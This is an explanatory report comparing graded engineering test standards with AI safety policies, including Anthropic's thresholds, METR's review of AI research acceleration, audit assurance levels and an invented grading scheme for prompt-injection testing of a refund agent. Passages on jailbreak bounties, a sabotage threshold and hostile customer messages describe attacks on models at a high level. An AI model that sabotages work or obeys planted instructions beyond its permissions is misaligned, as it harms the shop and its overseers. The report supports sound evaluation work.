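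Anthropic gave three main reasons. The first was what it called a "zone of ambiguity" around the thresholds. Its models could pass most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not prove that a model would help anyone make a weapon in a real laboratory. Anthropic supported a long trial in a wet lab, where people handle real biological materials, but the results were still ambiguous. By the time the trial ended, more powerful models were already available.

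Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Anthropic had expected the thresholds to persuade other companies and governments to act, but it could not make a strong case when it was unsure whether its own model had crossed one.

The third reason was that one company might not be able to reach the higher levels. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. RAND described its top security level, SL5, as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies.

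The old policy implied that Anthropic would stop developing or releasing models if it could not make them safe enough. The new policy dropped this commitment. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow unless others do. In place of the dropped commitment, it publishes a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a Risk Report on its models.

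Williams and Freund were worried at first, particularly about the pause. A public commitment meant that releasing an unsafe model would do more damage to Anthropic's reputation, and an actual pause would have been a strong warning to governments. A Risk Report in which Anthropic admits a high risk and justifies release anyway would have less effect. They also feared that other companies would weaken their own commitments without publishing more in return. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

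Williams and Freund became more positive as they studied the change. The old commitment already let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection. The commitment also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so might bring a costly pause. Williams and Freund preferred an open change to a promise that Anthropic would probably not keep. They also noted that the company had not weakened any safeguard already in place.

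The argument for honesty is persuasive, but it doesn't solve the enforcement problem. An outsider could have checked whether Anthropic paused, but would find it harder to tell when a company has fallen short of an "ambitious but achievable" goal that it is free to revise.

### The policy now in force

The current version, 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. It has four thresholds:

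| The AI can... | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more dangerous |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Apply such protections to a wider range of uses | The same argument, but for well-resourced groups |
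| Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely | Report on the systems' abilities, tendencies and monitoring | A strong argument that the systems will not do this |
| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Research into stronger security, records of all critical AI development, more checks on models and safeguards, and externally reviewed Risk Reports | A strong argument that covers top-tier states, company insiders and the models themselves |

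The last column comes closest to a scale of severity. The attackers that safeguards must resist range from individuals to well-funded groups to states, much as the pressure on a valve rises from one rating to the next. But Anthropic asks for an argument and lets the developer decide how to test it. It says it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

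The research threshold is partly numerical. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI capabilities start to improve at twice the earlier rate for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with automated research. In the second case, the trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of earlier progress in one year. Suppose that in a normal year a developer used three times as much computing power and made its methods three times as efficient. Its effective scale would be multiplied by 3 × 3 = 9 in one year and by 9 × 9 = 81 in two. To double the rate, the developer would therefore need an 81-fold gain in one year, not an 18-fold one.

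Anthropic compares the current rate of progress with the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest rate it saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. It has had to clarify this test twice. In April 2026 it explained that doubling researchers' productivity would not count by itself. In July it added that steady progress would not count either, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI.

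### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the European Union

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels, High and Critical. A model is High in an area such as cybersecurity if it could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and Critical if it could open up new ones. OpenAI starts with automated tests that it can easily repeat on many versions of a model. If the scores are high enough, it can accept that the model has reached the level or order a "deep dive", which may include expert testers or laboratory studies. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development as well.

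Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it runs early-warning evaluations whose alert threshold is below the critical level, which gives it time to respond. When a model reaches a critical level, the company strengthens its security against theft of the model. Before a public release, it also prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. For some research abilities, it also prepares a safety case before large-scale internal use.

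The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets the developers who sign it set the levels. For each serious risk, a developer must define tiers, mainly by capability, and explain at which tier the risk would become unacceptable. It must evaluate its models rigorously, make a real effort to elicit their capabilities, and normally bring in independent evaluators. These duties concern the quality of the testing, but reaching a higher tier does not trigger a harder test from a published list.

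The code is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. BSEE can cite API's test procedures, but the Commission has no equivalent for AI, so it has to decide how to test each model it investigates.

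### When does a higher level bring more testing?

In all four schemes, a higher level mainly triggers stronger protection, but there are exceptions. One is in the AI Act, which presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of such models must evaluate them and test them against deliberate attack, a duty that does not apply to smaller models. The Act calls for standardised protocols, but it does not list them or make them harder as models grow.

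OpenAI's deep dives and the extra stages in Anthropic's 2025 policy are another kind of exception, in which one result leads to a closer look. A laboratory does something similar when it repeats a valve test after a doubtful leak reading. The AI developer designs each closer look to settle which level the model has reached.

From October 2024, Anthropic's policy also required intensive red-teaming before general release of a model at ASL-3, with testers deliberately looking for ways past the safeguards. For internal use and sufficiently trusted users, it relied on access controls and monitoring instead. The red-teaming requirement is the part of the policy most like a validation grade, because a higher level brought a more demanding test of the safeguards. Like other rules based on use, it also depended on who would use the model and where. But the policy set no minimum number of testers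 or hours.

A later Anthropic goal was to develop an internal method for finding jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) that did at least as well as everyone in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* marks this goal as completed on October 6, 2026. The company had built an automated system and compared it with bounties that ran from April to September on its biological weapons filters. An outsider would need to know how good the bounty hunters were to judge how severe the automated test was.

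Under the last exception, Anthropic must obtain a full external review if a Risk Report covers a model that crosses its research threshold and the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. The higher level brings more scrutiny of the company's reasoning, but the reviewer does not have to run any particular test on the model.

### A threshold met by forecast

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report stated that the company's models had not crossed the research threshold, but with less confidence than before, according to SiliconANGLE. A post on the security blog ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), explains that the company's best task-based tests had become saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum to be told apart. The Risk Report also disclosed a gap in one of Anthropic's misuse filters that had gone unnoticed for 11 months, which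 shows that choosing the right safeguard level does not ensure that the safeguard is complete.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic conceded several objections to its reasoning without changing its conclusions. He liked that the company assessed both the total risk from its models and how much they added to the risk from other developers' models.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale. In the October version, Anthropic warned that it might not notice an acceleration until after it had happened. In early November, it added that this had already occurred. On November 10, it changed its answer and announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", rather than on what it had observed in current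 ones.

The day before, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2 and written in an accompanying document that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. The policy allows for this by counting a doubling that Anthropic can "observe or expect".

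A company has good reason to act on a forecast. Benchmark scores show how fast research was moving when researchers built the models, so a company that waits for proof may respond too late. API also lets some buyers assume a 3,000-foot danger radius for a new well, but it publishes that figure. Anthropic has not disclosed which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when it expects it.

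It is also unclear whether the announcement makes an external review compulsory. Anthropic's plans for this threshold include externally reviewed Risk Reports, but the clause that requires a full review applies when the company concludes that a particular model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic has not concluded this about Mythos 5.2. According to the filing, it was still evaluating the implications.

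### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had by then studied the same question inside the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

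METR's main measure was Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores. METR estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

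METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

Anthropic's threshold is a factor of 2, well inside this range. METR's measurement is therefore useful evidence that progress has sped up, but it can't show whether Anthropic is above or below the threshold. In the same way, a gauge that can only place a packer's gas leak between 15 and 28 cubic centimetres can't show whether the packer meets a limit of 20.

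Readers cannot fully check the measurement either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions and to disclose that there were redactions, so the public knows roughly what is missing. But much of the redacted evidence could support more than one interpretation, and readers have to trust that METR chose the right one.

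Other limits came from the arrangement itself. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that criticising a company's redactions could affect its own future access.

METR's reviews have still found things that Anthropic's own reports missed. METR (2026) examined the February Risk Report's section on automated research and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR thought the report's own evidence was inadequate, and agreed that the risk was very low only because of evidence from elsewhere.

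METR's verdict on the August report was also mixed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The public version gave the acceleration as less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner, METR calculated that the figures in the private version implied 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

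An API-licensed laboratory that tests a safety valve has an easier job than METR did. The laboratory follows a published procedure with a fixed leak limit, and a second laboratory could repeat the test on another valve of the same design. METR had to help work out what to measure as well as measure it, and nobody without similar access to Anthropic can repeat the work.

### Grading the audit

How far a reader can trust an outside review depends on how long the reviewers had, what they could see and whether the company could have misled them. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposed a scale for this with four AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1 to AAL-4. Unlike in the packer grades, a higher number means stronger assurance.

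AAL-1 is an audit of a company's systems over a limited period. Higher levels give auditors more time and deeper access to non-public information, so they depend less on what the company chooses to tell them. At AAL-4, verification is continuous and should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

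Some of this could become a legal requirement. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a US law covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, who would work inside AI companies with access similar to employees'. Anthropic, where Amodei is chief executive, has already begun working with such evaluators. They could see more than an auditor who visits for a few weeks, but how much the public learned would still depend on what they were free to publish.

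An assurance level describes how confident auditors can be in their findings, not how severe the developer's tests were. An oil company could pay an independent laboratory to witness an entire V6 packer test, inspect the instruments and interview the technicians. The company would then know for certain what the manufacturer had done, but the manufacturer could still have chosen an easy test. Similarly, an AAL-4 audit could confirm beyond doubt that a developer had asked its model a few simple questions, while an AAL-1 audit might cover a very demanding evaluation without being able to confirm that the developer had reported it accurately.

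## Does riskier use of AI bring harder tests?

The capability levels in AI developers' policies describe what a model can do. Other rules start with how the model is used, much as API's decision tree starts with the well. The same model might tidy a nurse's notes in one hospital and decide which patients go home in another, and these rules treat the two uses as separate cases.

A buyer who expects a harsher well can specify a harder test by name when ordering a packer. A riskier use of AI might also lead to a harder test, or only to more paperwork and meetings with a regulator.

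### How FDA rates the risk

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a drug is safe and effective enough to sell, and drug companies increasingly use AI to produce some of the evidence. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) proposes seven steps for deciding whether to trust a model in that role. The guidance does not cover AI that helps discover drugs or write applications. In June 2026, FDA still listed it as a draft and "not for implementation".

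The company first states the question it wants to answer. It then defines the context of use, which is the exact role the model will play, alongside any other evidence, in answering that question. Next it rates the model's risk on two factors. Model influence is how much the answer depends on the model. Decision consequence is how much harm a wrong answer could do and how likely that harm is.

In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants, who can then go home. The decision would be based only on the model's output, so the model's influence is high. A participant wrongly classified as low-risk might not get treatment in time, so the consequence is high too. FDA rates the overall risk as high.

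In FDA's other example, an AI system uses images to check how full each vial of an injectable drug is. The consequence is again high, because a badly filled vial could lead to a medication error. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample of vials from every batch. That lowers the model's influence, so the overall risk is medium.

The FDA says high-risk models should meet stricter acceptance criteria. It may ask for very little information about some low-risk models, but for high-risk ones it may ask for everything on a long list, including the source of the training data, how the company kept the test data separate, and a confidence interval for every performance figure. If a person will work with the model, the company should test the two together.

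The guidance is much more specific about documents than about tests. It sets no maximum for how many participants a model may wrongly send home, and no minimum for how many a test must include. The company proposes its own limits, and FDA strongly encourages it to discuss them before testing begins. Higher risk therefore brings more documents and review, but how much harder the test gets depends on what FDA and the company agree.

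FDA may provide more detail later. It has since developed ten guiding principles with the European Medicines Agency, according to FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. RAPS's *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* reports that the FDA drug centre also plans guidance on software assurance for AI in drug manufacturing and clinical investigations.

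If the evidence for a model falls short, the company can test it more rigorously or reduce its influence by adding other evidence. In the hospital example, a doctor could review every patient the model recommends sending home. Similarly, an operator whose packer would be outside its rated envelope can buy a stronger packer or reduce the load. The operator can check with a gauge that the load has fallen, but it is harder to confirm that a doctor's review has reduced the model's influence. If the doctor approves every case in ten seconds, the review hardly reduces it.

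### From risk to evidence

The FDA based its risk rating on V&V 40, a standard for computer simulations of medical devices. *In silico trials* (Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2021) explains how the standard works. "V&V" stands for verification and validation. For simulations, verification means checking that the computer solves the equations correctly, and validation means comparing its predictions with real measurements.

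V&V 40 divides the evidence into credibility factors, such as the quality of the software, the number of test samples and how well the predictions match the measurements. The company sets a goal for each factor, and a riskier model needs higher goals. The company must also consider applicability, or how closely the validation conditions resemble the context of use. For instance, engineers might validate a simulation of a hip implant by measuring the strain in a synthetic bone in a laboratory. The result is weaker evidence about patients, whose bones differ in shape and strength.

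*Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018), the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' V&V 40 standard, does not specify how rigorously a model must be checked for any particular use. Each company has to write its own scale of test severity, using "sound engineering judgment". Two companies with equally risky models could set very different goals and both follow the standard.

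ASME has since published a worked example (ASME, 2026) in which a simulation identifies the worst-case size of a knee implant component, so that a laboratory knows which size to test for fatigue. Packer laboratories make the same kind of choice when they test in the widest casing.

FDA's final guidance on simulations for medical devices, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), covers models built on physics or known mechanisms. For AI models that learn from data, the 2025 draft keeps V&V 40's way of rating risk and adds its own list of evidence.

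### Choosing a vaccine dose

*A Credibility Assessment Plan for an In Silico Model* (Curreli, Di Salvatore and colleagues, 2022) applied V&V 40 to a simulation that helps choose the dose of a tuberculosis vaccine for people who are already infected. The best dose is not always the largest. The simulation follows individual cells and microbes that move and react according to programmed rules. The V&V 40 method of setting evidence goals could also apply to a machine learning model, although this simulation is not one.

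At first, the simulation helps choose the dose, but the final decision is based on a clinical trial, so the simulation's influence is low. Curreli and colleagues rate the consequence of an error as medium, because a slightly wrong dose would make the treatment a little less effective and the trial would reveal a badly wrong one. The overall risk is low to medium, so they set low or medium goals for every kind of evidence.

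Some of their checks have numerical limits. When they change the volume of blood in the simulation and shift the date of infection by ten days, the predicted immune response must change by less than 10 percent. They also run the simulation 1,000 times with different random numbers to see whether the results follow a consistent pattern.

The comparison with real patients is much less demanding. It uses one published trial of one vaccine, with 12 patients at each of three doses, and compares group averages on three days. Curreli and colleagues set no limit on how far the simulation may differ from the patients.

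A strict limit would mean little with so few patients. Curreli and colleagues treat a standard deviation of about 70 percent of the average as typical of clinical studies. With 12 patients, the 95 percent margin of error on the average is roughly

1.96 × 70% ÷ √12 ≈ 40%.

A simulation that was wrong by 30 percent could therefore still appear to agree with the trial. To reduce the margin to 10 percent, the trial would need about

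(1.96 × 70 ÷ 10)² ≈ 190 patients per dose.

Curreli and colleagues eventually want the simulation to replace part of the clinical testing, which would give it a high influence. They promise "more extensive validation studies" for that use but do not specify them. The right-hand column below is one invented plan:

| | Low influence (actual plan) | High influence (invented plan) |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the simulation | Supports a choice that a trial will check | Replaces much of the trial |
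| Evidence for comparison | One trial of one vaccine | Several trials of different vaccines |
| Patients per dose | 12 | About 190 |
| What the team compares | Group averages | Individual patients as well as averages |
| Largest acceptable difference in averages | Not set | 10 percent, fixed in advance |

This would be a much harder test of the same simulation. But V&V 40 does not require 190 patients or a 10 percent limit, so another team could choose 40 patients and a 25 percent limit.

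The example also shows that influence and consequence are hard to judge separately. FDA says companies should judge the consequence without considering how they will use the model. Curreli and colleagues rated the consequence as medium partly because a trial would catch a badly wrong dose. If the simulation replaced the trial, nothing would catch the error, so the consequence might also need a higher rating.

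### The EU's high-risk class

The EU's AI Act has a single high-risk class with no grades inside it. *"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence* (Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways a system can fall into that class. An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, or is itself a product, that needs an independent assessment under certain EU laws, such as those on machinery. It is also normally high-risk if its purpose is on a list that includes some uses in recruitment and in the supply of water, gas and electricity.

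A system with a listed purpose can be exempt from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a narrow procedural task. Systems that profile people don't qualify for this exemption. Because the class depends on the system's purpose, all the high-risk duties apply if a company gives an existing system a new, high-risk purpose.

Those duties include risk management, quality assurance, data management, testing and documentation. The Act requires developers to test high-risk systems against measures and thresholds that suit the system's purpose. Developers choose these themselves but must do so in advance, so they cannot set the pass mark after seeing the score. The Act does not fix how severe the tests must be.

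Technical standards could fill that gap. Markussen and colleagues report that European standards bodies had until April 2025 to finish standards for high-risk systems. Once the European Commission approves them, a developer that follows them can presume it complies with the Act. If the standards include test procedures and limits, the high-risk class could start to work like a validation grade.

The duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed purposes and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

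### AI on an offshore platform

Markussen and colleagues at DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and offshore equipment, wrote their report for Havtil, the regulator of Norway's offshore industry. Havtil also has to decide how much testing an AI system needs. Their general answer is that testing effort should be proportional to how critical the system is.

An underwater inspection drone often does little damage if it hits something, so companies are expected to accept AI there fairly easily. An emergency shutdown system has to meet strict safety standards, and AI is not expected in those systems soon. Control systems, such as one that adjusts drilling equipment, are in between. Norwegian rules are written on the assumption that control systems will sometimes fail, so they require independent barriers, such as an automatic shutdown, to stop a failure from becoming an accident.

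A safety integrity level (SIL) is a grade for safety functions, and a higher level means stricter requirements for designing and checking the software. If a control system has no SIL, engineers must assume that it will develop a dangerous, undetected fault more than once every ten years. The standards recommend claiming at most a tenfold reduction in risk for a barrier that depends on a person.

Suppose an AI control system develops a dangerous fault once every five years, and an operator catches nine out of ten. That leaves one uncontrolled fault every 50 years per platform, or about one a year across 50 similar platforms. If an automatic shutdown that fails one time in 100 replaces the operator, the rate falls to one every 500 years per platform, even though the AI is no better and nobody has tested it any harder.

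A riskier use offshore may therefore bring a stronger barrier instead of a harder test of the AI. This is often sensible, because a shutdown system has fairly simple logic and is easier to test than the AI. But the barrier has to detect the danger without relying on the AI, which may not raise an alarm in a situation missing from its training. Operators can also miss a problem if the readings are only slightly abnormal. Markussen and colleagues therefore want the industry to look for ways to detect unsafe conditions automatically.

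The EU and Norwegian approaches can lead to different conclusions about the same system. If an AI fault could stop gas deliveries without endangering anyone on the platform, Havtil's rules are not particularly strict. Markussen and colleagues think the system would be high-risk under the AI Act, because losing their gas supply could harm people in Europe.

### Qualifying AI and maintaining it

Norwegian rules require companies to set criteria for developing, testing and using new technology. Havtil's guidelines refer them to a procedure called DNV-RP-A203. Markussen and colleagues say this procedure was written mainly for physical components, and they recommend combining it with other guidance for AI and qualifying the whole system, including the people who use it, not just the model.

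Tests cannot cover every combination of inputs that software might receive, so passing them all is not enough to show that the software is safe. This is true of ordinary software too, but some AI systems can also give different results for the same input.

Varying results make maintenance harder. When engineers change a program, they usually rerun the old tests to see whether anything else has changed, which is called regression testing. If the results vary even without a change to the program, a different answer may not mean that the change caused a fault. Markussen and colleagues leave this problem for the industry to solve.

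An AI system can also get worse even when nobody has changed it, because equipment ages or crews adopt new procedures. They recommend evaluating the system regularly on new data and retraining it if necessary.

DNV has a separate recommended practice for AI, DNV-RP-0671. According to DNV's *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (2023), it explains how to develop requirements for a particular system and show that the system meets them throughout its life. *Et rammeverk for trygg bruk og kvalitetssikring av KI* (Hafver, 2025), a presentation by a DNV researcher, describes the method, in which a company makes a claim, such as "this system is safe", and supports it with evidence and a written argument that others can examine. Each organisation involved produces its own part of the case, and agreements between them keep the parts consistent.

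DNV's *Recommended practice for assurance of AI-enabled systems* (DNV-RP-0671) sets requirements for the assurance process but leaves the requirements for the system to each case. A buyer whose supplier followed it can expect a written assurance argument, but doesn't know which tests the system passed. The practice also calls for continuous validation instead of approval for a fixed period, such as five years. It excludes the company's management system, which API audits before it licenses a manufacturer.

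Markussen and colleagues found no standard specifically for the safe use of AI in the petroleum industry. They suggest that companies write joint guidelines so that each does not have to interpret the general rules alone. DNV sells assurance services and would probably benefit from such work, but the companies would also gain a common basis for comparing suppliers.

### When shutting down is not an option

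An operator can shut down many offshore processes if the control system fails, but an aircraft has to keep flying. Some of its control software therefore has to be highly reliable in itself, which Markussen and colleagues consider by far the most demanding way to manage software risk.

For ordinary aircraft software, more danger does bring a harder test. The industry's standard, DO-178C, sets levels according to how serious a failure would be, and the level determines how thoroughly the tests must exercise the code. Take a program that sounds a warning if the aircraft is low and its wheels are up:

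| Worst effect of a failure | What the tests must show | Tests needed here |
|---|---|---|
| Major (Level C) | Every instruction runs | 1: low, wheels up |
| Hazardous (Level B) | Every decision also goes both ways | 2: add high, wheels up |
| Catastrophic (Level A) | Each condition can change the outcome by itself | 3: add low, wheels down |

This is very similar to a validation grade, because anyone can look up what each level adds, but it doesn't transfer well to AI. A programmer wrote the two conditions in the warning program, whereas a neural network mainly multiplies and adds numbers, and almost any input runs most of the same calculations. One test could therefore run nearly all the code and show very little about how the network would behave with another input.

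The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore uses a different scale for AI. At Level 1 the system assists a person, at Level 2 the two work as a team, and at Level 3 the system acts largely by itself. EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers the first two levels. The scale resembles FDA's model influence, since a person does less of the work at higher levels. EASA uses both the level and how critical the component is to decide which objectives from a published list the applicant has to meet.

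EASA's scheme comes closest to a validation grade among those that cover AI. Someone who knows a system's level and how critical it is can look up what the applicant had to show, which is not possible with V&V 40 or DNV's practice. Some objectives concern documents, but others require tests, such as an evaluation on data that the developers kept out of training. The scheme has no common pass limit, because the applicant chooses performance measures to suit each use. Two systems could therefore meet the same objectives with very different error rates. A packer standard written this way would require a gas test but let each manufacturer decide how much gas could leak.

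## What would a graded AI test look like?

A grade like V3 specifies the conditions of a test and the limit for passing it. A grade for AI would also have to specify how much effort the testers make, because they can nearly always try harder. V&V 40, DNV's practice and EASA's guidance each cover only part of this, so the grades R1 to R4 below are invented. They apply to one small AI system, an agent that issues refunds for an online shop.

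The agent reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and pays refunds within set permissions. Anyone can write to it, so some messages may contain hostile instructions, text that tries to make the agent do something the shop has not allowed. The test should show whether the agent still keeps to its permissions.

### Stating where a system may work

Among machines that make decisions, automated vehicles have the closest equivalent to a packer's envelope. A vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) describes the conditions in which it should work properly, such as the type of road and the weather. A car designed for highways in clear weather may be unsafe in a city or in snow, and a test on a dry highway would not reveal this.

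Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that AI systems in general need an operational design domain (ODD). Most audits measure general properties of a model without considering where anyone will use it. This leaves too many possible uses, and therefore too many possible harms, to assess. Companies also can't tell when they have taken a system outside the conditions it can handle. Khlaaf suggests describing the application, the people involved, the possible routes for harm or attack, protected characteristics such as age and disability, and the assets at stake. A model with several intended uses needs a risk assessment for each.

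The use of operational design domains (ODDs) has spread. Stettinger applies them to systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk in *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High Risk AI Based Systems*, and EASA wants an ODD for the machine learning part of an aircraft system.

A company can assess a general-purpose model for the use it plans without waiting for a method that covers every conceivable task, even though the model has no fixed domain and its developer can't list everything people will ask of it. Khlaaf gives the example of aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, not a "generic" vehicle for every kind of travel.

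This works for the refund agent because the shop decides what the agent is for. It works less well for an agent that does general office work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that conventional risk assessment requires a full list of a system's activities in advance, which nobody can write for an agent with a broad role. Companies usually restrict the agent until it fits the assessment, which limits it to narrow, procedural tasks. They could instead make the agent submit its plans for approval, or treat it like an apprentice and build up evidence over time, but neither approach is a type test, though both may be sensible.

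An ODD also does little to stop people who ignore it, such as those who want a model's help to make a weapon. Developers therefore still need to test for dangerous capabilities, whatever domain they declare.

### An envelope for the refund agent

The shop might set these limits:

| Part of the envelope | Limit |
|---|---|
| Tools and permissions | Can read the customer's own orders and refund up to $100 on an order that qualifies; must pass other requests to staff |
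| Unsupervised work | One conversation, with at most 30 actions |
| Users and input | Members of the public, writing in English, without attachments |
| Consequence of error | Loss of up to $300 per conversation |

As with a packer, the limits have to work in combination. Without the last one, an agent could give away $3,000 in one conversation by using all 30 actions to pay refunds, even if no refund exceeded $100.

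The limit on unsupervised work matters because people have fewer chances to step in during a long task. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that agents working on long tasks can be particularly vulnerable to manipulation. An agent also usually reads more text during a longer task, and any of it could be hostile. A pass at 30 actions would therefore be poor evidence about a version of the agent that works alone all day.

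The shop's payment software can enforce some of these limits, such as by rejecting any refund above $100, but it can't easily check whether a customer's story about a broken lamp meets the shop's rules. A grade has to specify whether a blocked attempt counts as a failure. For R1 to R4 it does, because the test is meant to measure the agent, and another shop might have weaker payment software. A buyer who cares only about lost money could reasonably prefer to count only the improper refunds that go through.

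### Grading the attacker

Just as a laboratory can make a packer test harder by switching from water to nitrogen, it can make the refund test harder by assuming a more capable attacker. Computer security already has ways to grade attackers.

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards. Evaluators rate an attack by its "attack potential", the effort it requires. *The public domain and the CEM attack potential mismatch* (Ruiz Gualda, 2009) lists five factors in this rating: time, expertise, knowledge of the product, window of opportunity and equipment. The developer states how strong an attacker the product should resist, and the evaluators test it against an attacker of that strength.

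Each factor has a points scale, and evaluators add up the points. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure digital devices, gives these ranges for four of the factors:

| Factor | Fewest points | Most points |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 (less than a week) | 19 (more than six months) |
| Expertise | 0 (layperson) | 8 (several kinds of expert) |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) | 11 (critical secrets) |
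| Window of opportunity | 0 (unlimited) | 10 (difficult) |

A layperson who copies a published attack in a few days scores 1 for the first three factors. If it takes the same person more than six months, the score is 19. A group of experts who know critical secrets and finish within a week scores 1 + 8 + 11 = 20. The last two attacks have almost the same total but little else in common, so a shop worried about dishonest employees should look at the separate scores as well.

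The smart-card version of the scheme scores the work of finding an attack separately from the work of using it. This distinction is important for the refund agent because somebody might need weeks to find a message that works, but others could then copy it in seconds. The Common Criteria scales also assume human attackers. With help from a capable AI model, an amateur may now need less time and expertise than the scales suggest.

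RAND's report on protecting model weights, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the kind of attacker each protects against. *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, explains that SL1 protects against amateurs, SL3 against crime syndicates or insiders, and SL5 against a state that has made the developer a priority target. According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from the company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, the report also identifies 38 distinct ways to attack and estimates which attackers, from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced nation states, could carry out each one.

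A later report, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, adapts the scheme to protect research ideas and describes it as "conditional rather than prescriptive". It specifies the protection a company would probably need against a particular attacker, and lets the company decide which attackers to plan for. A well operator makes a similar choice when it tells a supplier what pressure to expect.

RAND's levels describe defences, so a company could have every defence SL3 requires without anyone having tried to break in. The Common Criteria come closer to a validation grade because evaluators attack the product. The R grades combine RAND's ranking of attackers with the Common Criteria's way of measuring effort. They stop well below nation states, which have little reason to steal $300 from a shop.

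### Grading the testers

If testers fail to make the agent misbehave, the agent may be robust, or the testers may have lacked skill or time. A grade therefore needs to set a minimum for both skill and hours. The European security standard EN 17640 does something similar. Its catalogue entry, iTeh Standards' *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022), lists defined skill levels for evaluators and an estimated amount of work for each task.

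Access also matters, because testers who can read the agent's instructions and logs will probably find weaknesses faster than those who can only write to it as customers. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has guidance on a similar problem with hardware, which is how to rate an attack when evaluators have been given "open samples", whose secrets they already know. For the refund agent, inside access could partly make up for a short test, since a real attacker might have years.

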